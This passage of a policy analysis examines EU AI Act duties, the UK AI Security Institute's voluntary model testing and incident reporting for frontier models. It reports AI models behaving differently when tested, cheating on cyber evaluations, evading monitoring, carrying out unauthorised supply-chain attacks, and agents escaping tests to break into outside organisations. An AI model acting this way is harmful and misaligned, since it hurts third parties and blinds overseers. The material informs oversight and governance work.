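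In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's duties in the EU depend on whether it publishes the model's parameters. But if Meta's comparison is right, Muse Wonder probably belongs in the systemic-risk class. The open-source exemption would then not apply, and Meta would have to meet the Article 55 duties whether or not it published the parameters.

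A provider that does not follow the Code must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission expects it to report its measures and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. A provider that uses no external evaluators before release, but limits the model to a small group of vetted customers for six months, would have to explain why the limited release reveals dangerous abilities as reliably as outside testing would.

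Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. With signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they keep their commitments, so signing gives a company a clearer idea of what the AI Office will ask. Non-signatories have more freedom to choose their methods but less certainty that the Commission will accept them.

### How much test results can show

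Even a careful test can miss a rare dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model helps with an attack once in every 10,000 times someone tries to make it. A test with 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of producing even one such case, and the developer would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. If attackers made a million attempts after release, the model would help about 100 times.

Scores also depend on seemingly technical decisions, such as how to count refusals. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. If a model completes 60 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 10 and refuses 30, it scores 90% by OpenAI's method but 60% if refusals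 count as failures. OpenAI's method is more cautious because it is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss it.

The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring testers to guard against refusals that artificially lower a score, and companies to tell the AI Office how they scored each evaluation. These disclosures should expose a misleadingly low score, but only if someone at the AI Office reads the method as well as the result.

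A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which is a harder problem. It might hide an ability or act more cautiously than it would with real users, and more tests of the same kind would then repeat the error. Testers can make tests more realistic, read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected the test, or examine its internal activity. The Code requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk of such deception, but the best available methods may not be good enough.

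OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. According to Martino Lena, it released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. The Code gives less readable reasoning as an example of what a model report may need to disclose, because the AI Office needs to know when a safeguard is weakening. But disclosure does not make the reasoning easier to read. Monitoring after release can reveal behaviour that the tests missed, but if that behaviour involves a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, the discovery could come too late.

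The most common criticism of the Code is that companies set their own thresholds, so a developer that wants to release a model also decides what level of risk would prevent the release. Martino Lena adds that companies largely decide what counts as an adequate justification. Two developers with equally capable models could reach opposite decisions while each follows its own framework.

The drafters had reasons for leaving the thresholds open. The chapter's preamble describes the search for effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and says the Code should encourage developers to improve them. The field also had no agreed standard in 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to work on common risk tiers, concluded that a complete standard needed further work. A threshold fixed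 that year could have relied on a test that later models passed easily or learned to recognise, and companies would have had little reason to do more than the threshold required.

The Oxford experts recommended quantitative risk tiers where possible, as in aviation and nuclear safety, because they connect what a model can do to the harm it may cause. For example, if a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by one in 100,000, the expected harm would be ten deaths a year. Regulators could compare that figure between companies even if the companies used different tests. But nobody can yet estimate such a probability with much confidence, so an exact limit on expected deaths would hide how much guesswork the estimates involve.

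This is a good reason not to write permanent numbers into the Code, but it is a weaker reason to let every company choose its own method indefinitely. The AI Office receives all the signatories' frameworks and reports, so it can see which thresholds are unusually lenient and ask why. It can also issue guidance, and it plans to review the Code at least every two years. However, signatories would have to agree to any new version, and a company that disliked stricter thresholds could decline.

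Martino Lena also thinks fixed safety standards are unrealistic because the technology changes so fast. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, and that each developer state what it decided at each point and why. Outsiders could then see, for example, that one company counts refusals as successes and another as failures, which would help them compare the companies' results. But the second company would not have to change its method, so the AI Office would still have to challenge weak choices one by one.

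That kind of scrutiny is feasible only if the number of providers stays small. The experts who led the drafting wrote, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one so that the duties would apply only to the most advanced models.

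## Government testing and voluntary safety commitments in the UK

British governments ask frontier developers for two voluntary steps: publishing a safety framework and letting AISI test their models, preferably before release.

### The Seoul commitments

Both requests go back to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. That left open what a company should do if a test went badly. The UK and South Korea took up the question at a follow-up summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The companies promised to:

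- assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless they adequately reduced it;
- explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, including by protecting unreleased models from theft;
- not develop or release a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds;
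- give named roles in the company responsibility for all this, with enough resources;
- tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

The strongest of the Seoul commitments is the promise not to release a dangerous model, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its model has reached them. A company could promise not to release a model that gives a novice "substantial" help with a biological weapon, then test the model and conclude that the help is only moderate. The EU's Code has the same weakness, but the AI Office can question a company's results, and no one has that role under the Seoul commitments.

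Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first signatories, along with France's Mistral AI, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu.ai. Meta and xAI also signed, and the government had added more organisations by February 2025. The list is broad partly because signing requires little of companies. Meta accepted the Seoul commitments but not the EU's far more detailed Code.

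Under the Seoul text, companies should share with trusted bodies the details they cannot publish. These bodies include their "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the US government. The text does not guarantee AISI access to any model, so British access depends on separate arrangements between AISI and each developer.

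### AISI's agreements with developers

In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four companies that had agreed at Bletchley to give AISI access had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Testing increased later that year, when AISI and its American counterpart jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models.

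The AI Security Institute (AISI) has continuing partnerships with several developers. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published in September 2025, describes the work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and intended to help governments understand AI's risks and developers make their systems more secure. AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how society can withstand AI's effects.

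What the AI Security Institute (AISI) can learn depends on what a developer lets it see. The examples below come from *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of its publications, and its August 2026 incident report.

| What AISI works with | What it can find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A model with some safeguards switched off | The most the model could do for an attacker | Cyber tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5, 2026 |
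| A model with its safeguards on | How hard it is to get around them | An automated method for writing jailbreaks, February 2026 |
| A snapshot of an unreleased model | Problems the developer can still fix before release | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 |
| The developer's internal monitoring | Whether the company would notice its own AI agents misbehaving | Attacks on several companies' monitors, July 2026 |
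| A model anyone can download | Its capabilities, without the developer's consent | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't need the developer's agreement to test a downloadable model, but it usually has to wait until the model is public. These tests help officials judge how long only a few companies will have a dangerous ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

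AISI depends on companies' cooperation to test their closed models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that only legislation could change this.

### From access to findings

AISI has described its cyber evaluations in the most detail. The simplest are "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers hide a piece of data, the flag, in a computer system with a known weakness, and the model has to find the weakness and retrieve the flag. In a "cyber range", the model has to work its way through a whole simulated network.

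The model attempts each task several times, because it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers also limit the number of tokens it may use on each attempt. A low limit makes models easier to compare but understates what a patient attacker could achieve.

Staff then read the records of the model's actions, because the success rate alone can mislead. If a model gets the flag through a mistake in the test setup, for example, its score overstates its skill at the intended task. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

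The AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately tests models under permissive conditions. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, explained that AISI gave models open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what a criminal could get out of them. The report also disclosed that this testing had gone wrong. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

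Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. A sealed environment protects outsiders but removes tools a real attacker would have, so the results may understate the danger. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made and acknowledged that more work remained.

AISI tells developers what it finds so that they can fix problems, but it publishes only some of its results. British law does not specify who makes the final decision on publication. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* counted published performance tests for only two models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from late 2024. AISI then published no report on its blog about the dangerous capabilities of a single named model until April 2026, although it had tested dozens of models. Reports on named models have since become more common and cover Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6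 Astra.

A developer that disliked a report could refuse AISI access next time, so AISI has a reason to be tactful, but it still publishes unwelcome results. On 28 September 2026, while its access to new American models was in doubt, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

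### What the tests have found

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined two years of results. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. In 2025 a model also completed its first expert-level task, which would normally require up to ten years' experience. In biology and chemistry, models outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of knowledge and helped non-experts do laboratory work that they could not have done before.

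The report also found that safeguards had improved but protection varied substantially between developers, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Because AISI published combined results, a company choosing between two models could not tell from the report which supplier was safer.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

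Each of those tasks tests one skill, but a real attack links many steps. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

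The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had gained entry. The institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test included no security staff responding to the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed a second test, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure provides little evidence about its ability to attack such equipment.

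AISI later received a newer snapshot of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could be partly luck. The "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence of improvement, because the earlier version never completed that range. Testing before release may therefore understate the capabilities of the version customers receive if the developer keeps training the model after AISI has finished.

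*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, estimates the pace of progress from the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked for estimates on the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

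In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, a length of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about an hour and a half at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

The exact pace is uncertain. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens, so they cannot measure how much more it could do. The direction is better established, because the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of the models before Mythos Preview is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from separate software engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit.

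These findings help the government prepare. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, uses AISI's work in its guidance. But AISI can give early warning about a new model only if the developer shares it.

### How access came into doubt

In the summer of 2026, the US government began to control who could use the most advanced American models. It temporarily banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos out of concern that users could bypass the model's safeguards. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

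At the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without giving it to AISI. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI before a release. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week, so not every American developer was bypassing it yet.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

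The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1 as quickly as possible.

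Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 12 October that British officials had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The talks had taken place at the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. Narayan also said that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists and confirmed that it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

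The Telegraph had reported the day before that the White House had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The disruption lasted about five weeks if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

Narayan's example leaves some doubt about how completely access had returned, because the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, while Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model. Google was also already giving Argon to selected cyber defenders by 1 October (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). AISI may have started testing before then, but its tests were still under way after some outside users had the model.

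### What voluntary testing achieves

Voluntary testing has given the British government expertise that few other governments have. AISI's staff can read a developer's safety claims critically because they run similar tests themselves, and they can warn ministers about a new AI ability before criminals get hold of it. Developers benefit too, because vulnerabilities are cheaper to fix before a model is released, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of them at that stage.

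But the developer decides whether AISI can test a model, which version it gets and how long it has. Suppose a London company trains the 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples and plans to release it in Britain on 4 October. It could refuse to involve AISI. It could offer only the version with full safeguards, so that AISI could not see what the model would do for someone who got around them. Or it could hand over the full model on 27 September, leaving a week for tests that might need a month.

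If AISI found that a model could attack hospital networks, it could tell the company and warn ministers but could not stop the release. AISI wrote in 2024 that developers are ultimately responsible for the safety of their models. Narayan's advice to companies that cannot control the risks was "do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). An AISI test result does not give him the power to order this.

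Narayan also told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own models. AISI only partly reduces that reliance, because it needs the companies' permission to check their most important claims. The developers most willing to be tested may also be the most careful, so a good record among AISI's partners would be weak evidence about companies that did not take part.

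Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that cooperation brings deeper access than compulsion would, because a company under a legal duty might supply only what the law required, after its lawyers had reviewed every request. A willing partner can lend its engineers, share unfinished safeguards and explain results that puzzle the testers. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Whittaker says developers gave British and American testers "deep system access" in 2025. AISI's work on models without some of their safeguards and on companies' internal monitors also goes well beyond what an ordinary customer could do.

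This shows that voluntary access can be deep, but not that a legal duty would make access shallower. A law could set a minimum, such as a fixed number of weeks of access to a version of the model without safeguards, and leave companies free to offer more. The EU's Code similarly sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators. Still, the objection has some force for AISI, because developers may speak more frankly to a body that cannot fine them and might become guarded if its findings could lead to a ban.

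The events of September weaken the argument in a different way, because AISI's good relations with Anthropic and OpenAI did not protect it from a decision in Washington. A British right of access might not have helped much either. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it had no British sales to lose. For a model on general sale in Britain, such a condition would give the developer a commercial reason to resist a request like the White House's. But if the US government made such a request legally binding, the company would have to break one country's law or withdraw the model from Britain.

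Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access to models. Several other countries' safety institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI also help set requirements for private British testing firms, which the national accreditation service could then certify. This role would preserve some of AISI's influence if another government cut off its access, and certified firms could test products that AISI has no time to examine. But like AISI, those firms would need a developer's permission to test a closed model before release.

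## Reporting serious incidents

Tests before release miss some dangers, so Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They must report this to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

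In July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since added a reporting duty through SB 53.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as the Lyon company's recruitment tool, to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as an early warning system that also makes providers accountable. One event could trigger both duties, in which case the Lyon company would report on its tool and the model's developer would report on the model.

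### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
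- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters for models because they usually cause harm through someone else's actions. If a criminal gang used a model to attack a hospital and a patient died, the developer could have to report the incident even though the model had worked as designed.

The rest of the definition is less clear. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which industry has widely criticized. For example, the Act does not specify how much damage makes harm to property "serious", or whether copying a company's private data harms its property.

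The definition also requires actual harm, so a model's failed attempt to break into a power station does not meet it on its own. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap with the term "near misses", which does not appear in the Act. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) identifies three places where the Code's safety chapter relies on near misses. Signatories must consider them when identifying risks, and a near miss can require signatories to reassess their safety framework or update a model report. A signatory therefore has to keep track of the failed attack but need not file an incident report about it.

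### Deadlines and contents

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no fixed deadline. The Code gives signatories fixed periods, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
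| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the loss of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Suppose the Rotterdam company learns on 10 January 2028 that attackers used its model to disable a hospital network permanently, and that a patient died. The company must report the disruption by 12 January and the death by 20 January. Until it resolves the incident, it must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. If it resolves the incident on 1 March, its final report is due by 30 April, 60 days later.

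The initial report covers when the incident began and ended, who was harmed and how, which model was involved, the chain of events, and what the company has done or plans to do in response. Later reports add an analysis of the causes, including any safeguards that failed and related near misses. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

The Commission published a reporting template for these incidents in November 2025. Both the template and the Code state that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis thinks this makes companies more willing to report doubtful cases, since they would otherwise have a strong commercial reason to argue that an event fell below the threshold. However, the AI Office can still use the reported facts to investigate a breach.

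Because companies can report only the incidents they know about, the Code expects signatories to look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, and to tell users and downstream developers how to report problems.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about an incident that their company has not reported. The Commission has opened a confidential whistleblower tool for technology workers and a separate complaints tool for users, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026). Workers can contact the AI Office anonymously in any official EU language. Officials can ask follow-up questions through the encrypted channel without learning the worker's identity.

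Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. National laws based on the directive forbid employers from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing them. Code signatories also promise not to punish staff who raise concerns about systemic risk, and must remind staff every year of the company's whistleblower policy.

This protection is weakest in the United States, where most frontier developers have their staff. An engineer in San Francisco can use the Commission's tool, but if her employer dismisses her, she will probably have to rely on American law and the company's promise under the Code. A whistleblower in the EU also needs reasonable grounds to believe that she is reporting a breach, and these are difficult to establish when lawyers disagree about whether an incident was reportable.

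British employment law protects workers who disclose criminal offences, breaches of legal obligations or dangers to health and safety. A worker at a London AI developer could rely on the health and safety ground to disclose some AI incidents. She could not argue that the company had broken a duty to report incidents involving its model, because no British law imposes that duty on model developers as such.

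### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Ten days later, Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during security tests.

These cases led the AI Office to send both companies requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described them as the first test of the limits of the EU's rules. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither the Commission nor a court has decided whether the companies had a duty to report.

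### Were the models on the EU market?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces his remarks.

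A Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want this power, but it does not show that the Act grants it. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers activity before a model is put on the market, and an escape does not put a model on the market. The exemption's exclusion for "testing in real world conditions" does not seem to help the Commission either. The Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its agents to attack outsiders.

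The Commission has a better argument if a model was already on sale. The exemption covers activity before a model reaches the market, so it does not naturally cover further tests of a released one. The models in these cases differed:

- OpenAI's incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.
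- Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*.

If Opus 4.7 was on sale in the EU at the time, Anthropic would struggle to use the exemption for what that model did. The position of Mythos 5 is less certain because Anthropic and the US government have restricted access to Mythos models. OpenAI has a stronger defence for its unreleased model, but not necessarily for GPT-5.6 Sol. The dispute over testing may therefore matter more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, although people arguing about it in public mostly treat the two cases alike.

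The rules may apply even to an unreleased model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same pre-training run as a product on the EU market, the two would count as one model under the Commission's guidelines, and the AI Office could argue that the duties already applied. If it came from a new run, this argument fails. Only OpenAI can readily show which run the model came from.

The Commission also told Tech Policy Press that the systemic-risk duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of pre-training until retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). That position is more persuasive for a model that a company later sells in the EU than for one it never releases, because the Act regulates providers that place models on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled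 how the AI Office can use its powers before a company releases a model. He attributes the problem to the Act's origins as product legislation.

Other specialists are divided on whether the Hugging Face case had to be reported. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably falls outside the reporting duty because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Küsters considers the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. He recommends that the Commission use the Code, new guidance or a dedicated procedure to explain how developers should report incidents from such tests. Guidance would tell companies what the Commission expects, but it could not extend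 the Act, so a company could still challenge the Commission's view in court.

### Was the harm reportable?

Unauthorised access to a computer system is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49). To bring the Hugging Face case within the definition, the AI Office would have to show that the intrusion led to one of them.

According to Faisal, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face could argue that the cost of investigating and repairing its systems is serious harm to property. OpenAI could reply that the agents copied the code without destroying it, and that repair costs are a financial loss rather than harm to property. If the agents also obtained personal data, the AI Office might rely on the fundamental-rights category, since EU data protection law exists to protect such rights. It would still have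 to identify the obligation that somebody breached. The same questions arise in Anthropic's case, where the answers depend on what its models accessed at the three organisations.

The Code fits these events much better than the Act does, because it expressly includes cyberattacks and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Both companies have signed it. But the Code cannot add a fifth kind of harm to the statutory definition. If an intrusion caused none of the four harms, a signatory that missed the deadline would have broken its commitment under the Code but could argue that it had not broken Article 55. The AI Office might reply that the Code reflects how the Act should work in practice, and that a signatory cannot rely on the Code only when it is convenient.

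OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* observes that the company's handling of two less damaging incidents suggests it applies the reporting duty narrowly.

In one of them, OpenAI agents exchanged messages for about two months on a disused German-language wiki, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. Nobody has shown that this caused measurable harm, and Hennis doubts that it met the legal definition. Reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report about the wiki. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report it. Both accounts seem to be based on the same remarks in early September, in which Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box".

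The other case involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that it could not confirm their claim, and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report.

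Soares says the Act required the RubyGems report, but the definition does not support that claim. If OpenAI's account is right, there was nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right, an attempted attack that caused no harm would be a near miss. To show a breach of the reporting duty, the AI Office would need evidence that the agents got in or did damage.

But the Commission may not need to rely on that duty. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The duty to assess risk does not depend on proof of death, damage or another listed harm, so relying on it would avoid the problem of defining a serious incident. The companies could still argue that the testing exemption applied.

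### Who had to tell whom, and when

If the duty applied, OpenAI and Anthropic had to inform the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. Anthropic's incidents happened during evaluations with an outside testing partner, but Anthropic, as the model's provider, would still be responsible for reporting them. Article 55 does not require a developer to inform the public or the organisations its model attacked.

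The companies gave some of these notices anyway. Faisal reports that Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and told its testing partner and the affected organisations four days later. OpenAI said on 1 October that it had told more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems. An organisation that learns of an intrusion may then have its own duties. Under EU data protection law, for example, it normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a personal data breach that puts people at risk.

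If Anthropic knew by 23 July that its models had broken into the three organisations, the Code's five-day period ended on 28 July, three days before the public announcement. If only the 15-day category applied, the company had until 7 August. Both the deadline and the duty itself therefore depend on how the harm is legally classified.

A much longer delay can occur before the deadline starts to run. Küsters, drawing on a conference presentation by two OpenAI employees, says that the company's monitoring system failed to detect its agents' coordinated behaviour, and that staff discovered it about two months later while dealing with an unrelated outage. Outside researchers found the activity on the wiki. The Code's reporting period starts only when someone at the company knows that its model was involved, so a developer with poor monitoring can have fewer reports to make than a careful one.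 The AI Office could still argue that such a company had breached Article 55's separate duty to keep track of incidents.

### The UK clause on AI agents

British law deals with such incidents through computer security rules. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services (such as electricity and water suppliers) and some digital businesses to protect their systems and report serious disruptions. Unlike the AI Act, which requires the developer of the model involved to report, the Regulations place this duty on the organisation whose service is disrupted.

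The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend this system. As introduced in November 2025, it covers large data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. A regulated organisation would have to notify its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and send them a fuller report within 72 hours. The Bill would also cover some incidents that could have caused serious disruption but did not, so in this respect its reporting threshold is lower than the AI Act's.

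On 26 October 2026, the House of Lords agreed a new clause on AI agents that leaves the practical requirements to later regulations. Critics say the clause applies to foreign model developers, while the government's factsheet on "agentic AI resilience measures" says it is not a general framework for AI.

A law can deal only with cyber resilience and still apply to companies abroad. The 2018 regulations already do this by requiring certain foreign digital businesses that serve British customers to appoint a UK representative. The factsheet's description therefore does not answer the critics, whose concern is which companies the government could regulate.

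Whether the regulations directly bind a model developer depends on whom they make responsible for an agent. Suppose a British software firm uses an American developer's model to build an agent that orders medicines for a hospital in Leeds. The regulations could place duties on the hospital, the firm or the developer. Duties on the hospital or the firm would not directly bind the developer, but they could still affect it, because the hospital and the firm would probably ask for information and security guarantees in their contracts.

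Under the Bill as introduced, a regulator might also designate a model company as a critical supplier if the company supplied an essential service directly and a failure could seriously disrupt that service. Designation would depend on the company's role in the service, so a developer of a very powerful model with no such customers could not be designated this way. The EU's rules instead classify developers by their models' capabilities.

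The Bill began in the House of Commons, so MPs must agree to the Lords' clause before it can become law. Even after royal assent, companies would have no specific duties concerning agents until ministers made the regulations.

### What the companies would have had to report

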